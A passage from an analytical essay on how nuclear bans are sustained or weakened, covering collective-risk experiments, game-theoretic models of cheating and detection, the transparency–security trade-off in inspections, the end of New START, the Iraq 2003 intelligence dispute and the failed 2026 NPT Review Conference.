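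India's test of May 1974, which its government called a peaceful explosion, threatened the great powers even less directly. Other governments were worried because Indian scientists had taken the plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Oppenheimer's consultants had warned in 1946 that inspection would not be enough if countries ran dangerous plants themselves, but exporters acted on the problem only after India's test. Canada broke off nuclear cooperation with India, and the main supplier states agreed on shared export controls. Presidents Ford and Carter held back the commercial separation of plutonium in the United States, at a cost to American industry, in the hope that other countries would follow.

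In all three cases, the restriction had been proposed before the shock. Diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and Ireland called for a nonproliferation treaty that same year. Each shock seems to have moved an existing proposal up the agenda, and governments mostly restricted the particular thing that had just frightened them. These cases are a biased sample, however, because they are famous partly for the policy changes that followed. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, by contrast, the United States imposed sanctions on both but had lifted most of them by the end of 2001.

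### Two experiments on shared danger

Researchers can vary one property of a danger and hold the others fixed in experiments, but not in historical cases. The drawback is that the experiments use students and small sums of money. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) varied the likelihood of a loss. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group raised €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it did not, they all lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

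A player who paid a fair share of €20 was certain to keep the other €20 if the group reached its target. If nobody paid anything, each player would keep an average of €4 at a 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent, so paying was clearly worthwhile only at 90 per cent. Five of the ten groups reached the target at that risk, against one of ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. The likelihood of disaster made a large difference, but half the groups failed even at 90 per cent, when prevention was plainly in everyone's interest. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* later used the 90 per cent version as its baseline for testing what happens when some players are richer than others.

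Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked whether it matters what people are unsure about. They put 400 students in 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip earned each player in the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, everyone in it lost a further sum. Before buying, players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding.

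In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips and each player would lose €15 if it fell short. In the other versions, the experimenters replaced one or both of these numbers with a range, from 100 to 200 chips for the threshold and from €10 to €20 for the loss. A spinning wheel determined each actual value after everyone had contributed.

| What players did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought per group |
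|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Location of the threshold | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

The incentives explain most of this, because no player gains by holding back as long as the others contribute. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the group is on course to reach it exactly. A player who holds back one chip saves at most €1 and causes a loss of at least €10, even when the size of the loss is uncertain.

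Because the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range cuts the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 including the chip's ordinary return. An expensive chip costs €1 and gives the buyer back only €0.20, although it is worth €2 to the group. Each player is therefore better off leaving the expensive chips to the others, even though everyone would be better off if all bought them.

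Talking did not solve the problem. Players who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than players who knew it, but most of them broke their pledges. Of the players who knew the threshold, 98 per cent gave at least what they had promised. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, later found that groups can cope with small but not large uncertainty about the threshold.

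These games are good evidence about incentives but much weaker evidence about how governments behave. Barrett and Dannenberg assigned students to the versions at random, so the collapse of cooperation was very probably caused by the unknown threshold, not by differences between the players. But the players were anonymous equals who played once for small sums and could not punish one another, whereas states differ enormously in power, deal with one another for decades and can impose sanctions. The players also accepted the odds they were given, while governments argue about them. In both games the loss fell on everyone alike, but a state that builds a bomb while its neighbours do not may gain an advantage over them. The games therefore leave out the conflict that did most to defeat the Baruch Plan.

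The result about thresholds may still apply to nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how many nuclear-armed states would be too many. Nine have not produced a nuclear war, and a tenth would raise the risk by an unknown amount. A government asked to give up trade or risk a war to stop the tenth is in roughly the position of a player asked to buy an expensive chip. The NPT draws a clear line, but diplomats chose it, and crossing it does not set off a catastrophe. Where fear is not enough, Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the incentives, such as through trade restrictions against countries that stay outside an agreement. The treaty protecting the ozone layer used such restrictions. They are a form of coercion, and they can work even when governments disagree about how close the danger is.

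### Waltz, Sagan and whether more bombs mean more danger

Some scholars doubt that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that a slow spread might make the world more stable. Like Brodie in 1945, he relied on the fear of retaliation. He reasoned that even a few surviving warheads could destroy an attacker's cities, so new nuclear states would need only small arsenals and would not have to join an arms race. He thought their leaders only had to want to survive, not to be wise or democratic. In 2012 he applied the argument to Iran, where he thought a bomb would balance Israel's.

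Scott Sagan, a political scientist, replied that leaders share control of nuclear weapons with military organisations, which have their own routines and interests. Officers may favour attacking a rival before its arsenal is ready. They may also neglect the dull work of making weapons hard to destroy, and a rival may be tempted to attack a small arsenal without that protection. Military organisations also have accidents. Sagan found that during the Cuban missile crisis a guard at an American base shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and the resulting alarm sent pilots at another airfield running to nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer stopped them on the runway.

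Waltz could answer that none of these accidents led to a war, and that fear makes people careful when it matters. Sagan could answer that this was luck. The record does not settle which of them is right. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since the Soviet test of 1949, the chance of avoiding one until now would still have been about 46 per cent. The evidence from India and Pakistan is also mixed. They fought a war in 1999, a year after both had tested weapons, which counts against the claim that nuclear states avoid fighting each other. But the war stayed small, as Waltz would have predicted.

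Sagan's case seems stronger for policy, because it holds even if deterrence fails only occasionally, while Waltz's requires deterrence to work every time. But Waltz's argument explains why a frightened government may want a bomb even if it agrees that proliferation in general is dangerous. France defended its small arsenal in the 1960s on grounds much like his, and in the 1970s it joined other nuclear exporters in making the bomb harder for other countries to get.

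## How conflicts of interest weaken or sustain a ban

France wanted its own bomb and wanted other countries to go without one, and it could want both even if it judged the danger correctly. Governments have a conflict of interest when they agree on the facts but want different outcomes, so better information does not remove the conflict. A ban therefore has to hold even when each government would gain from breaking it, or suspects that the others would.

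### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to build a weapon or hold back. Game theorists score each outcome for each state, giving higher scores to outcomes that state prefers. The scores here are invented, and at first only their order matters.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 5 each |
| Only one builds | Builder 5, other 0 | Builder 3, other 0 |
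| Both build | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by building, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a state gets 5 by building and 3 by holding back. If the rival builds, the state gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Both therefore build and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back gains 2 by building, more than the 1 it gains if the rival builds too, so restraint requires a penalty for building.

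The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. Here a state wants to hold back if its rival does, and builds only because it fears that the rival will build. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If being the only unarmed state is worth −3 instead of 0, that threshold rises to two in three. Such states mostly need reassurance, and inspections may be enough to provide it.

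A government often cannot tell which game its rival is playing. If it wrongly believes the rival would cheat on any deal, it will arm, and the rival will then have good reason to arm too. People also disagree about which game describes a race to build superintelligence. Neither game fits every case. In both, a state should build nuclear weapons once its rival has, yet Japan, which had American protection, did not build them after North Korea did.

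### How soon cheating must come to light

States deal with one another for decades, so if one cheats now, its rival may stop showing restraint later. This can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Let T (5 in the table) be what a state gets in each period while it cheats unnoticed, R (3) what it gets from mutual restraint, and P (1) what it gets when both violate. The discount factor, d, is the value a state places now on one point in the next period, for example 0.9.

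Permanent restraint is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Now suppose a state cheats for k periods before its rival finds out, after which both build for good. Cheating is then worth

T(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + dᵏP/(1 − d).

Restraint is at least as good if R ≥ T − dᵏ(T − P), which can be rearranged as

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers from the table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, restraint holds if detection comes within six periods and fails if it takes seven.

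| Case | Longest delay at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, d = 0.9 | 6 periods |
| Cheating is more valuable (T = 9) | 2 periods |
| Government cares less about the future (d = 0.8) | 3 periods |
| Outsiders add a penalty after detection (P = −5) | 15 periods |

Faster detection and harsher punishment can therefore substitute for each other, within limits. The delay also includes the time other states need to agree on a response. By one account, the IAEA's Board took fifteen months to send its second finding against Iran to the Security Council.

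The formula overstates how easily a nuclear ban can be sustained, because it treats a cheater's advantage as ending when its rival finds out. A state that finishes a bomb before being detected can keep it. North Korea tested one in 2006 and still has its arsenal after many rounds of sanctions. For a nuclear ban to hold, cheating has to be detected before the weapon is ready, however patient the governments are.

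### When compliance is easy

States keep most of their treaties and rarely punish one another for breaches. In the early 1990s some scholars, notably Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that enforcement matters little. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and preferred consultation and technical help to sanctions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that states choose which treaties to sign, so high compliance may show only that a treaty requires little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She hears about as few mistakes at concerts in her own district as in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen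 easier pieces. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it.

Their model of a tariff agreement shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and have a discount factor of 0.95. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. As the cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so the retaliation has to last longer. Beyond a cut of about 37 per cent, even the threat of permanent retaliation does not deter cheating.

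Much Cold War arms control was shallow by this standard. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a 1972 agreement that froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers. The United States was not building any at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. SALT II, signed in 1979, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Both countries could largely carry out their existing plans while complying with the two agreements.

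The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required more of its members, and they broke it more often. Two American aircraft carriers were built at about 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding firmly to those it knew of or suspected.

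Downs and colleagues admit that some agreements around the end of the Cold War were much deeper and still had no provisions for enforcement. START, signed in 1991, cut warheads by about 40 per cent. They argue, however, that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody can say how many weapons it would otherwise have built. That is a fair point, but it also exposes a weakness in their argument, because judging a treaty's depth requires guessing what would have happened without it. Someone who already believes in enforcement can always guess that a successful treaty was shallow.

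Their warning applies strongly to the NPT. A country that never considered a bomb gives up almost nothing by complying, while one with a nuclear-armed enemy next door gives up a great deal. The treaty's overall compliance rate combines both kinds of country, so it is weak evidence of whether the treaty could hold without punishment among those that give up the most.

### Inspections that help an attacker

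Governments that want an arms control deal often refuse inspections, even though cheating is less attractive when rivals can detect it sooner. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that an inspector who checks a base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. A deal has to make cheating visible enough to deter it without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information to attack than keep the deal.

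The game above can illustrate the problem. Suppose inspectors have a chance q of catching a cheater in each period, instead of being certain to do so after a fixed delay. Restraint then holds if

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R)/(d(R − P)).

With the original numbers, q must be at least about 11 per cent. If cheating becomes more valuable and T rises to 9, q must be at least 33 per cent. Suppose that any inspections good enough to raise q above 20 per cent would reveal so much that the inspecting state would prefer to attack. A deal is then possible with the original numbers, but not when T is 9.

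Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection posed no risk to security, the two states in their model could always make a deal, even if one could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. Under perfect inspection, a state that saw its rival cheat would be no worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming until then. Suspicion alone therefore cannot explain why rivals arm, because they could remove it through inspection if inspection were safe.

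The great powers faced this trade-off in the years between the world wars. Warships took years to build and were hard to hide, so governments could limit them and rely on spies and newspapers to check compliance. They never limited air and land forces, because factories for civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared that France would stop relying on a British promise of protection if it found out. The naval violations that Downs and colleagues describe do not quite contradict this account, because spies could count battleships but not weigh them, and the British Admiralty expected to notice any large excess weight.

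In Iraq, the security organisation responsible for hiding Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning about his security. Meanwhile, the United States was encouraging plots against him and reportedly using inspection visits to contact plotters. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct visits to his palaces and guards. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think the war would have been avoided if inspectors could have checked for weapons without exposing Saddam's security. This seems too confident, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and might have invaded even if inspectors had found nothing.

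Agreements became possible when negotiators found ways to verify compliance that exposed fewer secrets. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it did not want to give Soviet inspectors such open access to its own factories. The 1987 treaty that eliminated these missiles instead relied on more limited inspections and a sensor at a factory gate, which could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The 2015 agreement with Iran likewise provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

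Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Nobody has measured how much of that arming the trade-off caused. If they are right about the trade-off, it is also hard to interpret a state's refusal to admit inspectors. Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025. It may be hiding material, or it may fear that whatever inspectors find will help its enemies choose their next targets, or both.

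A complete ban makes the trade-off worse. One secret warhead hardly matters when states are allowed hundreds, but it can transform the position of a state that is supposed to have none. Inspectors therefore have to search unarmed states more thoroughly, and many of those states have good reason to fear the countries whose nationals might be among the inspectors.

### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year of the other's facilities, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The pandemic halted these inspections in 2020, and they never resumed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he complained that Western countries wanted to inspect Russian bases while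 helping Ukraine attack them. His complaint illustrates the transparency–security trade-off, though he also had other reasons to put pressure on Washington.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's foreign minister then said that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. This is the same strategy as in the repeated game, except that compliance is monitored by satellites and spies instead of inspectors.

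American officials objected that New START left out Russia's many shorter-range nuclear weapons and all of China's. A third power that is free to build makes restraint less valuable to the other two. If R falls from 3 to 2 in the example, the longest tolerable delay before detection drops from six periods to two. By this reasoning, New START needed better inspections at the time it lost them.

China wants much deeper American and Russian cuts before it accepts any limits. It has a little over 600 warheads and they have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced no agreement on limiting their arsenals. The White House said they would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments that cannot agree to limit their own arsenals may still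 find it easier to agree on keeping nuclear weapons from other countries.

### Exceptions for friends

The states that enforce a ban also have conflicts of interest with one another, and each has partners it would rather not punish. The United States has made its largest exceptions for Israel, Pakistan and India.

Historians believe that President Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a private understanding in 1969. Israel would neither test nor announce a nuclear weapon, and Washington would stop pressing it to join the NPT. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, count deals that kept the Israeli and Pakistani arsenals opaque among the successes of American policy. They are partly right, since an undeclared bomb puts less public pressure on neighbours to respond. But Israel still has the bomb, and every government in the region knows that Washington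 accepted it.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan eased American pressure on Pakistan's nuclear programme. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme, but after the invasion that December it needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. It waived the sanctions and in 1981 agreed to a $3.2 billion aid package. From 1985, American law allowed most aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush signed these certificates until 1989, while the programme advanced. By 1990, when Bush stopped signing, American interests had changed more than the evidence had, because Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before.

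The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to an Indian nuclear test, requires buyers outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. In September 2008 it exempted India from this rule. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors, kept its military ones closed and repeated its promise not to test. The United States pushed for the exemption because it wanted India as a partner as China grew stronger, and several smaller members reluctantly agreed. Supporters argued that some inspections were better than none. China later supplied two more reactors to Pakistan, which had no exemption, arguing that an older contract covered them.

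Governments outside these deals complain of unfairness. The exceptions also let a state lower its risk of punishment by becoming useful to an enforcer, whereas punishment was random in the model of an overstretched coalition.

Commercial rivalry also weakens a ban. In 2014 the United States wanted Vietnam to make a binding commitment not to enrich uranium in return for nuclear cooperation. Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors on easier terms, and Washington settled for a non-binding statement of intent. By then the United States had lost much of its influence as a supplier. Anderson and colleagues cite a count in which American companies supplied only 4 of the 33 foreign-built reactors begun since 2000, while Russian and Chinese companies supplied 19.

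Even a coalition that agrees on the target may disagree about what to demand. None of the powers negotiating with Iran alongside the United States before 2015 wanted to insist that Iran dismantle its civilian nuclear industry for good. The Obama administration kept the coalition together by accepting less than that. When President Trump left the resulting agreement in 2018, some American allies began looking for ways to help Iran avoid American sanctions.

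### Poison gas and ozone

Two bans have held fairly well, and both covered things that most governments could do without. *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert who read one article on each case, gives a sceptical account of both. It quotes a Politico article claiming that militaries resist bans on weapons that kill effectively and accept bans on weapons they don't need.

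Gas was a disappointing weapon in the First World War. Soldiers soon had masks, and the wind sometimes blew the gas back over the troops who had released it. It killed about 91,000 soldiers, far fewer than artillery and machine guns did. In 1925 most major powers accepted a ban on its use, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possession as well. The convention's members have since destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of declared agents, mostly from Russian and American stockpiles.

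Gas was more useful against people who had no protection. Iraq used it against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and Syria used nerve agent near Damascus in 2013. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that year under the threat of American air strikes and surrendered its declared stocks, but international investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again. The countries that gave up the largest stocks had nuclear weapons and well-equipped armies, so they needed gas less than Syria did.

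The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. According to an analysis quoted in *What does it take to ban a thing?*, eighteen companies made most of the world's supply. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of it but earned only 3 per cent of its revenue from CFCs. The US government opposed a ban until 1986, when DuPont had substitutes, and European governments resisted until their own companies had them too.

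Conflicts of interest can give parties a reason to enforce a ban as well as to violate one. Once DuPont could sell a replacement, it had a reason to support banning the cheaper product its rivals were selling. The recognised nuclear-weapon states have a similar motive to support the NPT, which lets them keep nuclear weapons while most of their rivals have none. The theory that the superpowers ran the treaty as a cartel relies on this motive.

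Companies had substitutes for CFCs partly because of public pressure and the prospect of regulation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, customers boycotted CFC products, and DuPont invested heavily in alternatives once the science was clear. Downs and colleagues treat the Montreal Protocol as another shallow treaty because most of the early reductions came before ratification, but governments went on to tighten it until it phased out CFCs almost entirely.

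### Do states ban only what they do not need?

The sceptical thesis can easily become circular. If every successful ban counts as proof that nobody needed the banned technology, no evidence could refute the thesis. A fair test has to judge need by something other than the ban's success, such as what states did before the ban or when their circumstances changed.

The landmine ban supports the sceptics' case. More than 160 countries joined the treaty, but the United States, Russia, China and India stayed out. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states joined when they felt safe, but in 2025 they decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack and thought they might need the mines.

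Nuclear history fits the thesis less well. Taiwan and South Korea had a serious use for a bomb because they faced armed enemies, and both had begun to work towards one. They stopped under pressure from the protector they depended on. West Germany also had reason to want a bomb, with Soviet armies on its border, but it gave up the option while American troops were there to defend it.

A weaker version of the thesis is still defensible. States seldom give up something they need unless others provide a substitute or put enough pressure on them. DuPont's chemists supplied the replacement for CFCs, and American security guarantees gave Taiwan and South Korea part of the protection they had sought from nuclear weapons. Nobody has found a comparable substitute for the arsenals of the United States, Russia or China, and no coalition is strong enough to make those states disarm.

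## How disagreement makes a ban hard to enforce

Governments that want the same ban can still disagree about whether someone has broken it, whether it is fair, or who may decide. A rough way to tell such disagreement from a conflict of interest is to ask whether the dispute would end if both sides saw and trusted the same evidence. An inspection could settle a dispute over whether a building holds centrifuges, but it could not have settled whether France should have its own bomb, because nobody doubted that France was building one.

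Disputes about fairness or authority depend more on a standard than on a fact, so the test becomes whether a ruling from a judge both sides accept would end the dispute. The test is still hard to apply from outside, because governments have a reason to disguise interests as doubts. Saying they are not convinced is easier to defend in public than saying they would lose an oil contract.

### One alarm, two conclusions

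Suppose inspectors have an alarm that goes off for 90 per cent of the states that cheat and 10 per cent of those that don't. It goes off for a state that a trusting observer had given a 5 per cent chance of cheating and a suspicious observer had given a 50 per cent chance.

The trusting and suspicious observers can both reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree about whether an alarm is correct. Of 1,000 such states, the trusting observer expects 50 to cheat and 950 to be innocent. The alarm would go off for 45 of the cheats and 95 of the innocent states, so 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 per cent, would be correct. The suspicious observer expects 500 of the 1,000 to cheat. The alarm would go off for 450 of the cheats and 50 of the innocent states, so 90 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

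Whether the two observers can act together depends on the proposed response. Let C be the harm of imposing that response on an innocent state and M the harm of letting a cheat go. Acting does less expected harm than inaction if the probability of cheating is above C/(C + M). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and only the more suspicious observer will want to act. If the response is only a demand for inspections, C might be a ninth of M, which lowers the threshold to 10 per cent, and both observers will agree to act.

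| What the observers learn | Started at 5% | Started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 32% | 90% |
| Two independent alarms | 81% | 99% |
| One alarm from a source they think would accuse half of all innocent states | 9% | 64% |

More evidence brings the observers closer to agreement, but only if it is independent and they trust it. A second warning adds no evidence if it repeats the same defector's story.

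A clean inspection can divide observers just as much. If the next inspection raises no alarm, an observer who was 90 per cent sure that the country was cheating should drop to 50 per cent. But an observer who was equally sure and believes that inspectors miss 80 per cent of cheats will drop only to 89 per cent.

### Iraq, 2002–2003

Iraq had given other governments good reason for suspicion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret nuclear programme that earlier inspections had missed. They left in 1998 without accounting for all of Iraq's old chemical and biological weapons.

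In August 2002 the US vice president, Dick Cheney, said there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In September a British government dossier claimed that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order and had sought uranium in Africa. In October a US intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's analysts dissented, and experts at the Energy Department doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for centrifuges.

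The Security Council could still agree on a response that required little of its members. On 8 November 2002 all fifteen voted for Resolution 1441, giving Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and sending inspectors back. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA under Mohamed ElBaradei looked for nuclear work. Over the next four months Blix's teams alone carried out more than 700 inspections.

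Both sides could find support in the inspectors' reports. Blix told the Council in January that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament and could not account for thousands of old chemical bombs. In February he said his teams had found only a few empty chemical munitions, and he warned against assuming that missing weapons still existed. On 7 March ElBaradei reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. He thought the tubes were probably for rockets, and said documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Blix said that Iraq was destroying banned missiles and that he needed months, not years, to finish his work.

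The American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, had meanwhile told the Council that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. He cited four sources, but most of the detail came from one, an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball. The CIA had never interviewed him, and he later admitted inventing the story.

The United States, Britain and Spain then proposed a resolution that would have cleared the way for war. France, Russia and Germany wanted inspections to continue, and President Jacques Chirac said France would vote no. The sponsors withdrew their draft on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found only old, decayed munitions. The group also thought that Saddam Hussein hoped to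 resume work once sanctions ended, and that he had left it unclear whether he still had banned weapons partly to deter Iran.

Better evidence might not have ended the dispute. French and German intelligence services also suspected that Iraq was hiding something, so the governments disagreed less about how likely this was than about what to do about it. Their interests also differed. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, while Russia had oil contracts and unpaid loans to protect. Four months of inspections barely changed Washington's position. An official who wanted the war anyway would have reacted this way, but so would one who sincerely expected a guilty Iraq to pass inspections, like the observer whose estimate drops only to 89 per cent.

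### What a false alarm does to later ones

An accuser who turns out to be wrong is less persuasive next time. For example, people might think there is a 50 per cent chance that a state is breaking the ban, and that the accuser correctly accuses 90 per cent of guilty states. If they also think it wrongly accuses 10 per cent of innocent states, an accusation will raise their suspicion to 90 per cent. If they come to think it wrongly accuses 45 per cent, the same accusation will raise their suspicion only to 67 per cent.

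American claims about North Korea seem to have met similar doubts. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. In 2004 a senior Chinese diplomat said the United States had still not produced convincing evidence. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. The doubters had dismissed a real danger too easily, though the plant does not prove that every American claim from 2002 was right.

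In August 2013 British members of parliament voted by 285 to 272 against a motion that would have prepared the way for strikes on Syria after the nerve-agent attack near Damascus. The prime minister, David Cameron, acknowledged that the Iraq war had poisoned public opinion. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin a few weeks later. Neither this case nor China's is clear evidence of the effect of disagreement, because China had its own reasons not to press a neighbour and many members of parliament simply didn't want another war.

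### Is the rule fair?

Few people dispute which states have nuclear weapons, but many dispute whether the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have kept their promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The five can reply that the world has far fewer warheads than in 1986. Their critics note that several of them are modernising or enlarging their arsenals more than half a century after the treaty took effect.

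In 1996 the judges of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, issued something close to a ruling on this dispute. They unanimously advised that states must pursue nuclear disarmament talks in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. The opinion was not binding, and the nuclear-armed states continued much as before. By the test above, a good part of the dispute is therefore a conflict of interest, although people on both sides sincerely believe that justice is on their side.

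Frustration with the NPT led to the TPNW, a ban treaty adopted on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. It forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks. The United States, Britain and France said the same day that they did not intend ever to join, arguing that the treaty ignored the dangers that made deterrence necessary.

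The ban came into force in 2021 with broad support but no coalition to enforce it. It contains no penalties, and it leaves its members to choose later which authority would verify disarmament. Supporters hope that it will stigmatise the weapons over time, but no government is yet known to have given up a warhead because of it.

A sense of unfairness can also make the NPT harder to enforce. Brazil has refused the stricter inspections that the IAEA has offered since 1997, and its 2008 defence strategy said it would accept no further commitments until the nuclear-armed states made progress on disarmament. Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge designs, so its complaint may partly be an excuse. Most NPT members have accepted the stricter inspections despite the same grievance, which suggests that unfairness alone seldom decides what a government does.

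### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members review the treaty about every five years and adopt a final document only if nobody objects. In 2026, diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks but failed to agree on one, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, stopped seeking agreement on 22 May. He said a very important reason for the failure was a paragraph stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons.

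Iran objected to a text that named Iran but no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence that named Iran. The two governments disagreed about blame, but both could accept the rule in that sentence. Iran had promised much the same when it joined the NPT, and officially it doesn't want a bomb.

By the last day of the talks, negotiators had already cut most of the passages that might have drawn objections. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, lists some of them: Iran's non-compliance, concern about North Korea's programme, and a direct call on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

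Accounts of why the conference failed differ, much as the delegates did. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the failure to differing views on disarmament. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) argues that a single regional issue caused the failure, as in 2015 and 2022, and that these conferences should not focus on such issues. In Chernenko's interview for the newspaper Kommersant, *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия* (2026), the head of Russia's delegation pointed to the conduct of Israel and the United States. The divisions remained in November, according to Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026).

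Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime", which may be too strong, because the treaty's obligations do not depend on a final document. Its members have agreed on a full review at only four of eleven conferences. After the failure in 1990, France and China joined the treaty, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But the members had never before failed three times in a row, and the great powers were getting along better in the 1990s.

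### Are the sanctions on Iran in force?

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran expected disagreement over enforcement and tried to settle it in advance. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, lifted earlier UN sanctions but included a "snapback" clause. If any participant notified the Council that another was seriously breaking its commitments, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could normally block sanctions with a veto, but they could not stop these from returning if Britain, France or the United States vetoed the resolution to keep them lifted.

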